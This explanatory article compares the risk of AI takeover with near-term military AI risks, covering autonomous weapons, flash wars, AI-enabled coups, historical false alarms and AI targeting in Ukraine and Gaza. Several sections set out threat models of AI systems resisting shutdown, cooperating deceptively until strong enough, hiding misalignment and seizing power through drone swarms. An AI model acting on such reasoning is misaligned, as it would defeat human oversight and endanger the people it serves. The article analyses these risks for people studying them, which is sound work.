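# AI taking over weapons or the world, compared with the near-term risks of military AI

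## What it means for AI to control weapons

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in images, sort intelligence, plan operations and fly drones. This raises two worries that are easy to confuse, because "AI controlling weapons" can mean either. One is about systems that armies already own or soon will. A machine might hit the wrong target, two machines might push a crisis into a war, or somebody might misuse them. The other is that AI systems might turn military force against the people they serve and take power themselves, which has never happened.

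One hypothetical weapon is enough to distinguish the two. A country might have a swarm of several hundred armed drones that share sensor data and coordinate their movements without a pilot for each aircraft, while an AI system at headquarters assigns them areas and tasks. Such a swarm would be slightly beyond what companies have shown in public. *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), an article in the Russian outlet Vesti relaying reporting by The Times, counted at least six European companies that had tested having one person control 18 drones. American contractors had demonstrated networks of more than 100, and the Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500.

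Now let four things happen.

- Near the front, the software takes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier, and the drones destroy it.
- On a disputed border the swarm meets a rival swarm. A drone fires, the other side's drones answer within a second, and hundreds are shooting before an officer on either side can call a halt.
- A general who commands the swarm sends it to surround parliament and declares himself head of government.
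- The AI system at headquarters sends the swarm against its own government, on nobody's orders, and holds on to power afterwards.

The bus incident is an error, the border fight is escalation, the general's move is an AI-enabled coup, and the headquarters system's attack is an AI takeover. All four could involve the same model of drone, but the conditions behind them are very different.

### The bus and the border

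The simplest version of the bus scenario requires an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons exist. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone whose software chose the target, although it relied on a map that people had drawn. The scenario also requires that the software encounters something its training did not cover and that nobody corrects it in time.

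Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that image recognition could well become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake in a dark alley. Judging whether the man with the rifle is an enemy is much harder, because in some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Scharre calls these systems "brittle" because they do well in familiar conditions and fail badly in unfamiliar ones. People make the problem worse because, after watching a machine do one task well, they tend to assume it will be good at similar tasks.

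Adding a person to the chain is only a partial safeguard. A human in the loop must approve each of the swarm's attacks, while a human on the loop watches and can stop them. The software may instead be only a decision-support system, which analyses data or recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. The bus can still burn under any of these arrangements because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a failure scenario in which a controller has seen good results for so long that he stops scrutinising new ones.

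In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe the same slide in military staffs. The software begins to rank and filter options before anyone sees them, the pace leaves less time for thought, and a person who used to decide ends up supervising. They also interpret the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) as requiring human involvement in every engagement. Scharre says that senior officers talk as if humans had to stay in the loop, but that this is not official policy. His account probably deserves more weight because he helped write the original policy. The two accounts are compatible only if "involvement" can mean as little as a commander switching the weapon on.

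The border fight can end in disaster even if each swarm does exactly what its designers wanted, which is to shoot back fast. This is called a flash war, an unintended escalation between automated systems that react to each other faster than people can intervene. It happens only if both sides have automated their responses and neither has a way to halt both swarms together. A human on the loop is a weak protection because he can stop only his own drones, and if he does so alone, he probably loses them.

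Vague orders are also a problem. Scharre points out that an officer can work with guidance such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", and he doubts that software would grasp the consequences in the same way. The stakes are highest where a fight of this kind could trigger nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on the order.

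AI could come to control weapons without having aims of its own if armies keep handing over more of the work, and they have reasons to. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting completely. One such incentive is needing fewer people. According to Scharre, 10,000 remotely piloted drones need 10,000 pilots, whereas one person could launch 100 autonomous drones with a single instruction.

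### The general and the headquarters system

An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a person or small group using AI, and people still rule afterwards. In the general's coup, the swarm does what he wants, so making it more reliably obedient would only make him safer. He needs hard power, the ability to compel by physical force, as armies and police do. Until now, would-be rulers have had to get it from soldiers, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, argues that machines loyal to one leader would remove that check, and that a fraction of a country's forces might be enough to seize power.

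The swarm must put the general's orders above the law and be strong or quick enough that the rest of the army does not intervene. The link that carries his orders is then a single point of failure, because compromising that one person, machine or program would be enough to take control of a decisive share of the force.

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize lasting power from human governments on their own account, with no general leading them. This requires as much force as a coup and much else, including misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment need not involve malice or feelings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and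 went to the old spot. Training had produced a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in the same place.

A headquarters system with a fault like that is still a long way from ruling a country. The same assessment gives three conditions for losing control of an AI system in the severe sense:

- The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control. For the swarm this would include hiding a plan from the people who monitor it, carrying the plan through over a long period, and defeating attempts to shut it down.
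- It must have a propensity to use those capabilities in harmful ways. A system that could deceive its operators, but never does, is not the danger here.
- Its deployment must give it the access and opportunity. Somebody has connected it to armed drones and authorised it to direct them, or it can gain that access by itself.

"Lastingly" adds a requirement that the three conditions leave implicit. After the government falls, people or other machines must keep supplying drones with power, spare parts and repairs.

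So a swarm could bomb its own defence ministry without taking over anything. The cause could be a fault in the software that tells friend from foe, which would make it an accident like the bus. The general or a foreign hacker could also be behind it. An observer might not be able to tell these cases apart on the first morning. They differ in whose aim the attack serves, if anyone's, and in who rules a year later.

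Even those tests can leave it unclear whether a human or an AI has taken over. The Forethought researchers note that plotters might unwittingly use AI systems that conceal their misalignment, and that the coup could succeed for a while before those systems took power from the plotters. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post that introduces the study, one participant imagines a leader who believes he is in charge, while the AI systems, which are certain to prevail eventually, keep him on because he is useful in foreign affairs. If power belongs to whoever nobody else can remove, that would be an AI takeover from the start.

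### Handing over control and losing it

People use "loss of control" for several kinds of event. Broadly, it means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and the loss may be brief and local or permanent and general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that in American defence documents it can also mean an adversary gaining control of a nuclear weapon, with no AI involved.

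Stix and colleagues propose their own scale with two axes, severity and persistence. A "deviation" does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" one is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction. On this scale, the bus counts as a deviation despite the deaths, and a border fight that grows into a war is bounded. The takeover fits less well, because an AI system could rule permanently over a living population without causing extinction, and they set human disempowerment aside as too uncertain to place.

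*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps more with the swarm. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and Chin and colleagues insist on specifying who has control and at what level. When the swarm hits the bus, the operator has lost control of one attack, but the government still commands its army. In the coup, parliament loses control and the general gains it. In the border fight, both governments lose control of events and nobody gains it, including the machines. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI system acquiring it.

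The two worries differ in how control passes to a machine. People can delegate it, or an AI system can seize it. Several recent works make this distinction in different terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people who passively cede control and AI systems that actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes losing control *to* AI, when people surrender it or find they cannot resist, from losing control *of* AI, when the system gets round its safeguards. Only the takeover requires an AI system to seize control. The bus, the border fight and the general's coup all grow out of delegation, though in the coup one man keeps control and everyone else loses it.

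Seizing control of weapons is different from being given it, but an AI system that has been given some control has less left to seize. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the danger from an AI system depends on how critical its environment is, what it can access and what it has permission to do. An army that lets one system direct a drone swarm because that wins battles increases all three, even if no system is misaligned. A system without that role would first have to break into the swarm's controls.

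### What "long-term" means

Writers on AI commonly call the bus a near-term problem and the takeover a long-term one. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers in AI ethics used these two labels and found four separate ideas packed into them. "Long-term" can refer to:

- capabilities: the problem needs AI systems much more advanced than today's;
- impacts: the consequences fall much further in the future;
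- certainty: the problem is more speculative and less well understood;
- extremity: the harm would be particularly large in scale.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are each a spectrum, and only capabilities and impacts relate to time. Certainty and extremity describe the kind of harm, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them mainly as people's reasons for working on one problem rather than another.

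The four often occur together, which is why one word seems enough for all of them, but they don't have to. Suppose the border fight draws in two nuclear powers and ends in a nuclear exchange. On capabilities, this is a near-term problem, since it requires little more than fast automated weapons on both sides. On the other three, it is very long-term, because the effects would last for generations, nobody has ever observed such a chain of events, and many millions of people could die.

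Calling a takeover "less imminent" means that it would come later, not that it is less probable or would be less bad. Suppose one disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year from 2027 on, while another cannot happen before 2035 but has a 30 per cent chance of happening between then and 2100. The first is more imminent, but its chance of happening by 2100 is about 7 per cent, less than a quarter of the second's.

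Experts have talked past each other on this point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem now. People can reasonably disagree about that, but a survey of when superhuman AI will arrive can't settle it.

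Timing still matters to anyone deciding what to guard against this year. Armies already have everything the bus case requires, and the border fight would require little more. What else would the takeover require, and how much of that is still missing in December 2026?

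## How two separate debates formed, 1945 to 2021

Computers were part of nuclear command and control decades before armies talked about AI. Their failures are the best early evidence of how people behave when a computer warns them of an attack.

### False alarms in Colorado

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, collected data from satellites and radars and sent its findings by computer to other command posts, including one at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Officers were used to alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counted 147 conference calls about possible threats to North America in the eighteen months to June 1980, as well as 3,703 routine ones. Only four alarms reached the next level,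 which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Two of those four came from NORAD's own computers. On 9 November 1979 the screens showed a mass attack, with 1,400 Soviet missiles according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion, because software that simulated an attack to test the computers had somehow got into the live display.

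Nobody found the exact cause. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force's chief of staff that months of testing had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. In any case, the underlying error was to run drills and real warnings on the same equipment. GAO, the congressional audit office, thought such accidents were preventable. According to its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD afterwards built a separate site to keep software testing away from the live system.

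A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, it randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. At about 2.25 in the morning SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD's staff couldn't see the mistake because they had no display of what their own system was sending.

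SAC's duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his orders required at any sign of attack. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern, and different posts had different numbers. Even so, the duty officer at the Pentagon called in the senior officers, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific, and the alert lasted 33 minutes. On 6 June the fault came back while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews out again. Engineers had changed the program to recognise a repeat, but it did not identify the error immediately, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter.

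Hart and Goldwater thought that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the electronics' errors. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs both alarms minute by minute, is much less comforting. Officers who could see that the satellites and radars had found nothing still took random numbers on a screen seriously, and their checklists had no step for doubting the computer. The senators were right that nobody came close to launching anything, but the chip's output was obvious nonsense. A modern AI system could produce a wrong assessment that looked sensible, and calling headquarters would not help much if nobody there knew how the software had reached it.

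In the most famous story from these months, William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, woke Brzezinski by telephone to report 250 incoming missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) gives 3 June 1980. June seems likelier, because the chip that failed then produced numbers full of twos and Odom mentioned having listened to that night's conference call.

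### Petrov and Perimeter

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds above a missile field in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors, which could happen only near the equinox. Scharre describes the same brittleness in modern image recognition.

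The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and the satellite images did not confirm a launch. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. Scharre argued that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done whatever its programmers had specified, regardless of whether the new sensor was trustworthy or such an attack made sense.

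In 2000 Forden, Podvig and a colleague called the Petrov incident "all but disastrous", but Podvig has since become more doubtful that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, points out that Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating. In response to the alarm, the General Staff would at most have sent a preliminary command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but is not one. Podvig's later view deserves more weight because it considers the whole chain of command rather than one bunker. It also changes the lesson, because although Petrov's judgement was good, the system he worked in did not require anyone to launch missiles in the next ten minutes.

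Distrust of the equipment helped too. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. The others recognised the order as a mistake, probably because they had seen so many. Automation bias is a danger when machines usually work, but these officers were used to errors.

The Soviet leadership also feared that a surprise strike would kill its members before they could order retaliation, so it had Perimeter built, a system of command rockets that would fly over the missile fields and transmit launch orders directly to the silos. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with its designers and described it as almost entirely automated. The General Staff would switch it on in a crisis. If the system then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions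 nearby, it would produce the launch order itself, and a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

Podvig disagrees about how much Perimeter could do alone. Soviet documents show that planners discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but too few leaders supported it and it never went into operation. Somebody would still have had to assess the situation. Those documents are probably better evidence than the designers' recollections, although Podvig accepts that outsiders don't know how much freedom the crew had. No source reports that Perimeter ever failed. It belongs in this history because leaders deliberately arranged for others to act, with a lot of automation, when the leaders no longer could.

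### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system, then the world's most sophisticated naval air-defence system, correctly tracked the plane as it climbed, but the crew took it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. He ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

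Leaks from the inquiry put the blame on the sailors, as the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* suggests, but the Aegis system may also have contributed. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, says that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Cox presents this as fact, whereas *The Vicennes incident*, a study of the altitude error, treats the swap as only one possible explanation.

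The official record does not explain the error. In an endorsement attached to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its data were accurate. He nevertheless recommended studying how the large display could show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and doing more work on helping officers pick out crucial information. The crew therefore made the error despite having accurate data, but the design of the displays had made it easier to make.

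The nearby frigate USS Sides had a less advanced radar. Its captain, David Carlson, watched the plane climb and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better system, had more accurate information.

Fifteen years later, in Iraq, crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a machine that was wrong, an error known as automation bias. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies approaching objects and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported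 a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating routine was largely automatic and that training had taught crews to trust the software.

Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automated air defences since at least the 1980s but have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. That makes it hard to estimate from these incidents how often similar ones would happen with wider use. None of the machines involved had aims of its own.

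### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

The other line of thought begins with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who studied during the Second World War how to predict an aircraft's path so that anti-aircraft guns could hit it. In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* printed his refusal to share his work with a researcher developing guided missiles. At that stage he worried about the soldiers and governments who would use the results.

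By 1960 Wiener was also worried about the machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, he discussed a draughts program that had learned to beat its programmer. He argued that such a machine could act faster than people could follow, and that they might understand what it was doing only when it was too late to stop it. They therefore needed to be sure that the purpose they had put into it was the one they really wanted. He gave the military example of a machine that learned to win war games by the wrong scoring rules, which might recommend a policy that brought "a nominal victory on points" and destroyed the country.

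People who study flash wars later took up the part of Wiener's warning about speed, and people who study misalignment took up the part about purpose. Wiener saw these as one problem, because a wrong purpose matters most when nobody has time to correct it.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He did not explain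 how to make it docile, and he did not discuss military uses.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned this into an argument about power. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after somebody has switched the system off or changed its goal. A capable system would therefore have reasons to seek resources and to resist interference, whatever it ultimately wanted.
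2. While it was still weaker than the people around it, it would do best by cooperating. Good behaviour at that stage would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.
3. If it became far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research, it could prepare in secret and act once it no longer expected anyone to be able to stop it.

In Bostrom's scenario, a superintelligent system uses weapons only at the end, and nobody needs to give it control of them. He mentions that it might hack into existing weapons or manipulate governments, but he thinks these methods could be needlessly slow compared with inventing something better. Avoiding autonomous weapons would therefore make an army no safer in this scenario.

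The third step matters most. A system with an enormous lead over everyone else can make up for having no soldiers, factories or drones, but one that is only somewhat better than its opponents cannot easily do so, and what people have already connected it to then matters a good deal. Much of the later disagreement about whether military AI is relevant to takeover comes from different assumptions about the size of the lead.

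### Two campaigns and a joke about Mars

The two debates often involved the same people. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published two open letters. In January it called for research to keep AI systems, including very advanced ones, robust and beneficial. In July it called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk signed both letters.

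The July letter warned that autonomous weapons would be cheap and feasible "within years, not decades", and that unlike nuclear weapons they needed no rare materials. If any major power pushed ahead, it predicted, an arms race would follow, and these weapons would become the Kalashnikovs of the future, available to terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter did not argue that machines might take over. That was sensible for a campaign that had to persuade diplomats, but it meant that the argument for a ban relied only on near-term harm.

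Many AI researchers wanted nothing to do with the question of AI taking over the world. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought a race of killer robots was possible in the far future, but that nothing useful could be done about it yet. Russell answered in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that people were in effect planning to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what it would breathe on arrival. Ng assumed that there would be plenty of warning, and Russell assumed that a solution might take longer to find than the danger would take to arrive, but the comparisons themselves are not evidence for either assumption.

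People who feared military AI disagreed about which of its dangers to fear. In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners showed at the treaty talks in Geneva. In the film, a company presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and unknown attackers soon use them to murder politicians and students. Scharre, who took the risks of autonomous weapons seriously, thought the film misleading. He objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that it assumed governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against them. Russell and three co-authors replied that he was too confident on all three points.

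Scharre's own main worry was a flash war, which he compared to events in the stock market, where algorithms trade in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, a large American fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it in a few minutes, and no single program had to malfunction. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard stopped futures trading for five seconds.

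Armies have no equivalent of those five seconds. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is no way to call a timeout in a war. He also explained why commanders might automate against their own wishes, quoting Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster.

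The crash is good evidence that programs that each look sensible can cause a disaster when they interact. It is weaker evidence about war, because traders on every side of the market had already handed their decisions to machines, and armies have not done so where it would matter most. Scharre used the comparison to show what to avoid building.

### Was a ban worth the effort?

If Bostrom was right that a takeover did not depend on armies' weapons, people who cared mainly about takeover might be wasting their time campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made this case to the effective altruism community after Musk and more than 100 other experts appealed to the United Nations in August 2017.

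Bogosian argued that removing one kind of weapon would barely slow down an advanced AI system, which could use social manipulation, hacking, biotechnology or robots it built itself. He also argued that a ban would not prevent an AI arms race, because AI would still be valuable to national economies and the rest of the military, and that states would not give up the weapons if they really were vital to national security. He thought military AI might be a good place to develop safety standards for AI in general, because armies test equipment strictly and watchdogs pay attention to machines that kill.

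He also doubted the near-term harms. Using a simple model of the costs of war, he calculated that replacing soldiers with robots would increase total casualties only if governments regarded the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. On escalation, he conceded that machines would react faster, but argued that an incident without casualties might be easier to settle, because a government can pay compensation for a wrecked drone but not for a dead soldier.

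Bogosian's point about compensation is a real objection to the flash war argument, but it applies only while the machines are destroying each other and have not yet reached a city or a crewed ship. His claim about security is weaker. He supposed that a machine able to replace a soldier would share the soldier's scepticism about strange and unlawful orders. People who worry about misalignment or coups doubt exactly this, and he offered no evidence for it.

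Readers answered Bogosian on two points. First, cheap autonomous weapons might become the cheapest means of mass killing, because they remove the need for somebody to aim and fire. Second, the more important AI became to armies, the harder it would be for governments to share information about it and coordinate, which could be bad for safety. On this second argument, even if a takeover would not need armed drones, as Bogosian argued, military competition could still make one more likely by hurrying the developers.

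Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, takes a position between the two in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. It considers autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for great-power war, nuclear war and the risks of artificial general intelligence, so it thinks the subject deserves funding. But it agrees with Bogosian that a ban is the wrong priority, and instead recommends research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures between the states most likely to use the weapons. This seems the stronger position, because Bogosian showed at most that a ban would not stop a superintelligent system, and there are plenty of other reasons to limit what armies automate.

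### Attempts to bring the debates together

In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their dispute was a distraction. He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Anyone in the second group could support the same social norms, the same technical research on making AI beneficial and many of the same policies, whatever they believed about when the risks would arrive. Because policymakers and most AI researchers cared more about near-term AI, he thought futurists would often achieve more by working on that.

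Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge made a similar appeal in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They called the division a mistake and wanted more attention to the connections between the two sets of problems, since the research people do now and the institutions they set up will affect how well they can deal with more powerful systems later. Prunkl and Whittlestone's analysis of the two labels followed a year later.

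Neither paper was mainly about weapons, which are a hard test for both. Baum's advice is close to the opposite of Bogosian's, and which of them is right again depends on the size of the lead. Rules for drone swarms will not do much against a system so capable that it can invent its own arsenal. But if the danger comes from a system that gains power through access that armies have given it, the same rules would help with the bus, the border fight and the takeover.

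### Why takeover counted as long-term

By 2021, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, most people in both camps still thought takeover was well in the future. The most common reason was that AI wasn't good enough. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could only play Go. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, wrote fluent paragraphs but could not carry out a project lasting several days, let alone a secret one. Ng's view that there was nothing useful to work on yet also rested mostly on the limits of AI at the time, since nobody had a system that could attempt a takeover and that researchers could study.

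A second reason was that the most capable AI systems and the weapons belonged to different institutions. Bogosian observed that, as far as anyone could tell, no military was at the cutting edge of AI, because the best researchers worked in universities and technology companies. A contract could give a military access to the most capable systems without any improvement in the technology.

Scharre attributed officers' reluctance to give up decisions to a healthy scepticism about systems that sometimes get things wrong. To that extent, their reluctance too depended on the weakness of AI and would probably fade as the systems improved. But he also thought human control was worth keeping for its own sake, above all for managing escalation, and better software does not remove that reason.

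In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article in *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Some social animals evolved that drive because it helped them survive and reproduce, but engineers have no need to build it into a machine. If they were right, a takeover would remain unlikely however capable AI became. Bostrom had already given the opposing view, that a system could seek power merely because power is useful for almost any other goal. Nobody could properly test the two views in 2019, because no AI system could yet make and carry out a long plan in the world.

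## AI in targeting and drones, 2022 to 2026

Arguments about future machines did little to stop armies from adopting the AI already available. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Israel went to war in Gaza in October 2023, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. In all three wars, AI took over work that soldiers used to do by hand, though at different stages of an attack.

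### The steps of an attack

An attack on a target on the ground usually goes through six steps:

1. Sensing: cameras, radars, satellites and telephone intercepts collect data about an area.
2. Target recognition: a person or a program concludes that a shape in an image is a tank, or that the owner of a telephone is a fighter.
3. Recommendation: a staff or a program ranks the possible targets and may suggest a weapon for each.
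4. Human approval: somebody decides whether to attack.
5. Navigation: the weapon travels to the area.
6. Final approach: the weapon homes in over the last few hundred metres.

The table shows who or what typically does each step in three cases. Ukraine's most common weapon of this kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge that a pilot steers through its camera. Lavender and Gospel are Israeli targeting programs, and the Maven Smart System is the main American one.

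| Step | Ukrainian FPV drones | Lavender and Gospel | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Cameras, with a pilot watching | Software sorts surveillance data | Software combines images and other intelligence |
| Target recognition | Usually the pilot, sometimes software | Software | Software, with analysts checking |
| Recommendation | Usually none | Software | Software |
| Human approval | The pilot or a commander | An officer | An officer |
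| Navigation | Usually the pilot, sometimes software | Outside the system | Outside the system |
| Final approach | The pilot, or software on some drones | Outside the system | Outside the system |

Ukraine has mostly automated the last stage of an attack. Israel and the United States use AI earlier, in decision-support systems such as Lavender, Gospel and Maven that help people decide what to attack. Autonomous weapons are older than these wars. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator.

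### Drones in Ukraine

An FPV drone depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam and which often fails as the drone nears the ground, so Ukrainian developers automated the final approach. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone keeps that part of the image in the centre of the camera's view until impact, even if the link breaks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that such autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

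The pilot still chooses the target in this arrangement. But other programs can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, or pick out vehicles in the video. A drone that combines all of these programs needs a person only to confirm the target, and removing that step is a small change to the software. Jamming gives armies a reason besides saving manpower to make this change, because a drone that needs a person's approval can't attack when the approval is blocked.

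Outsiders cannot easily tell how often drones already attack with full autonomy, because wreckage does not show whether a person or software picked the target. Maas and colleagues noted that drones capable of full autonomy had reportedly flown in Ukraine in 2022, but that it was hard to establish whether any had attacked in that mode.

Such software is brittle in the way Scharre describes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that an enemy can exploit this with decoys or by corrupting the training data. Thousands of drones running the same software share its weaknesses, whereas a tired pilot's mistake affects only one drone.

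### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli military uses two AI systems to recommend targets, Gospel for buildings and Lavender for people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine produced 100 a day during the short war of May 2021, but he did not give an error rate.

Most of the published numbers on Lavender come from the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, which the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published in April 2024. According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. Officers had checked a sample by hand and found that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, but the army used the system anyway.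 One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 did not belong on the list. The number of people killed by mistake is a different figure, because the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked, and many of the dead were relatives or neighbours of the target. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the officers were anonymous, but the officers' accounts agreed in unusual detail.

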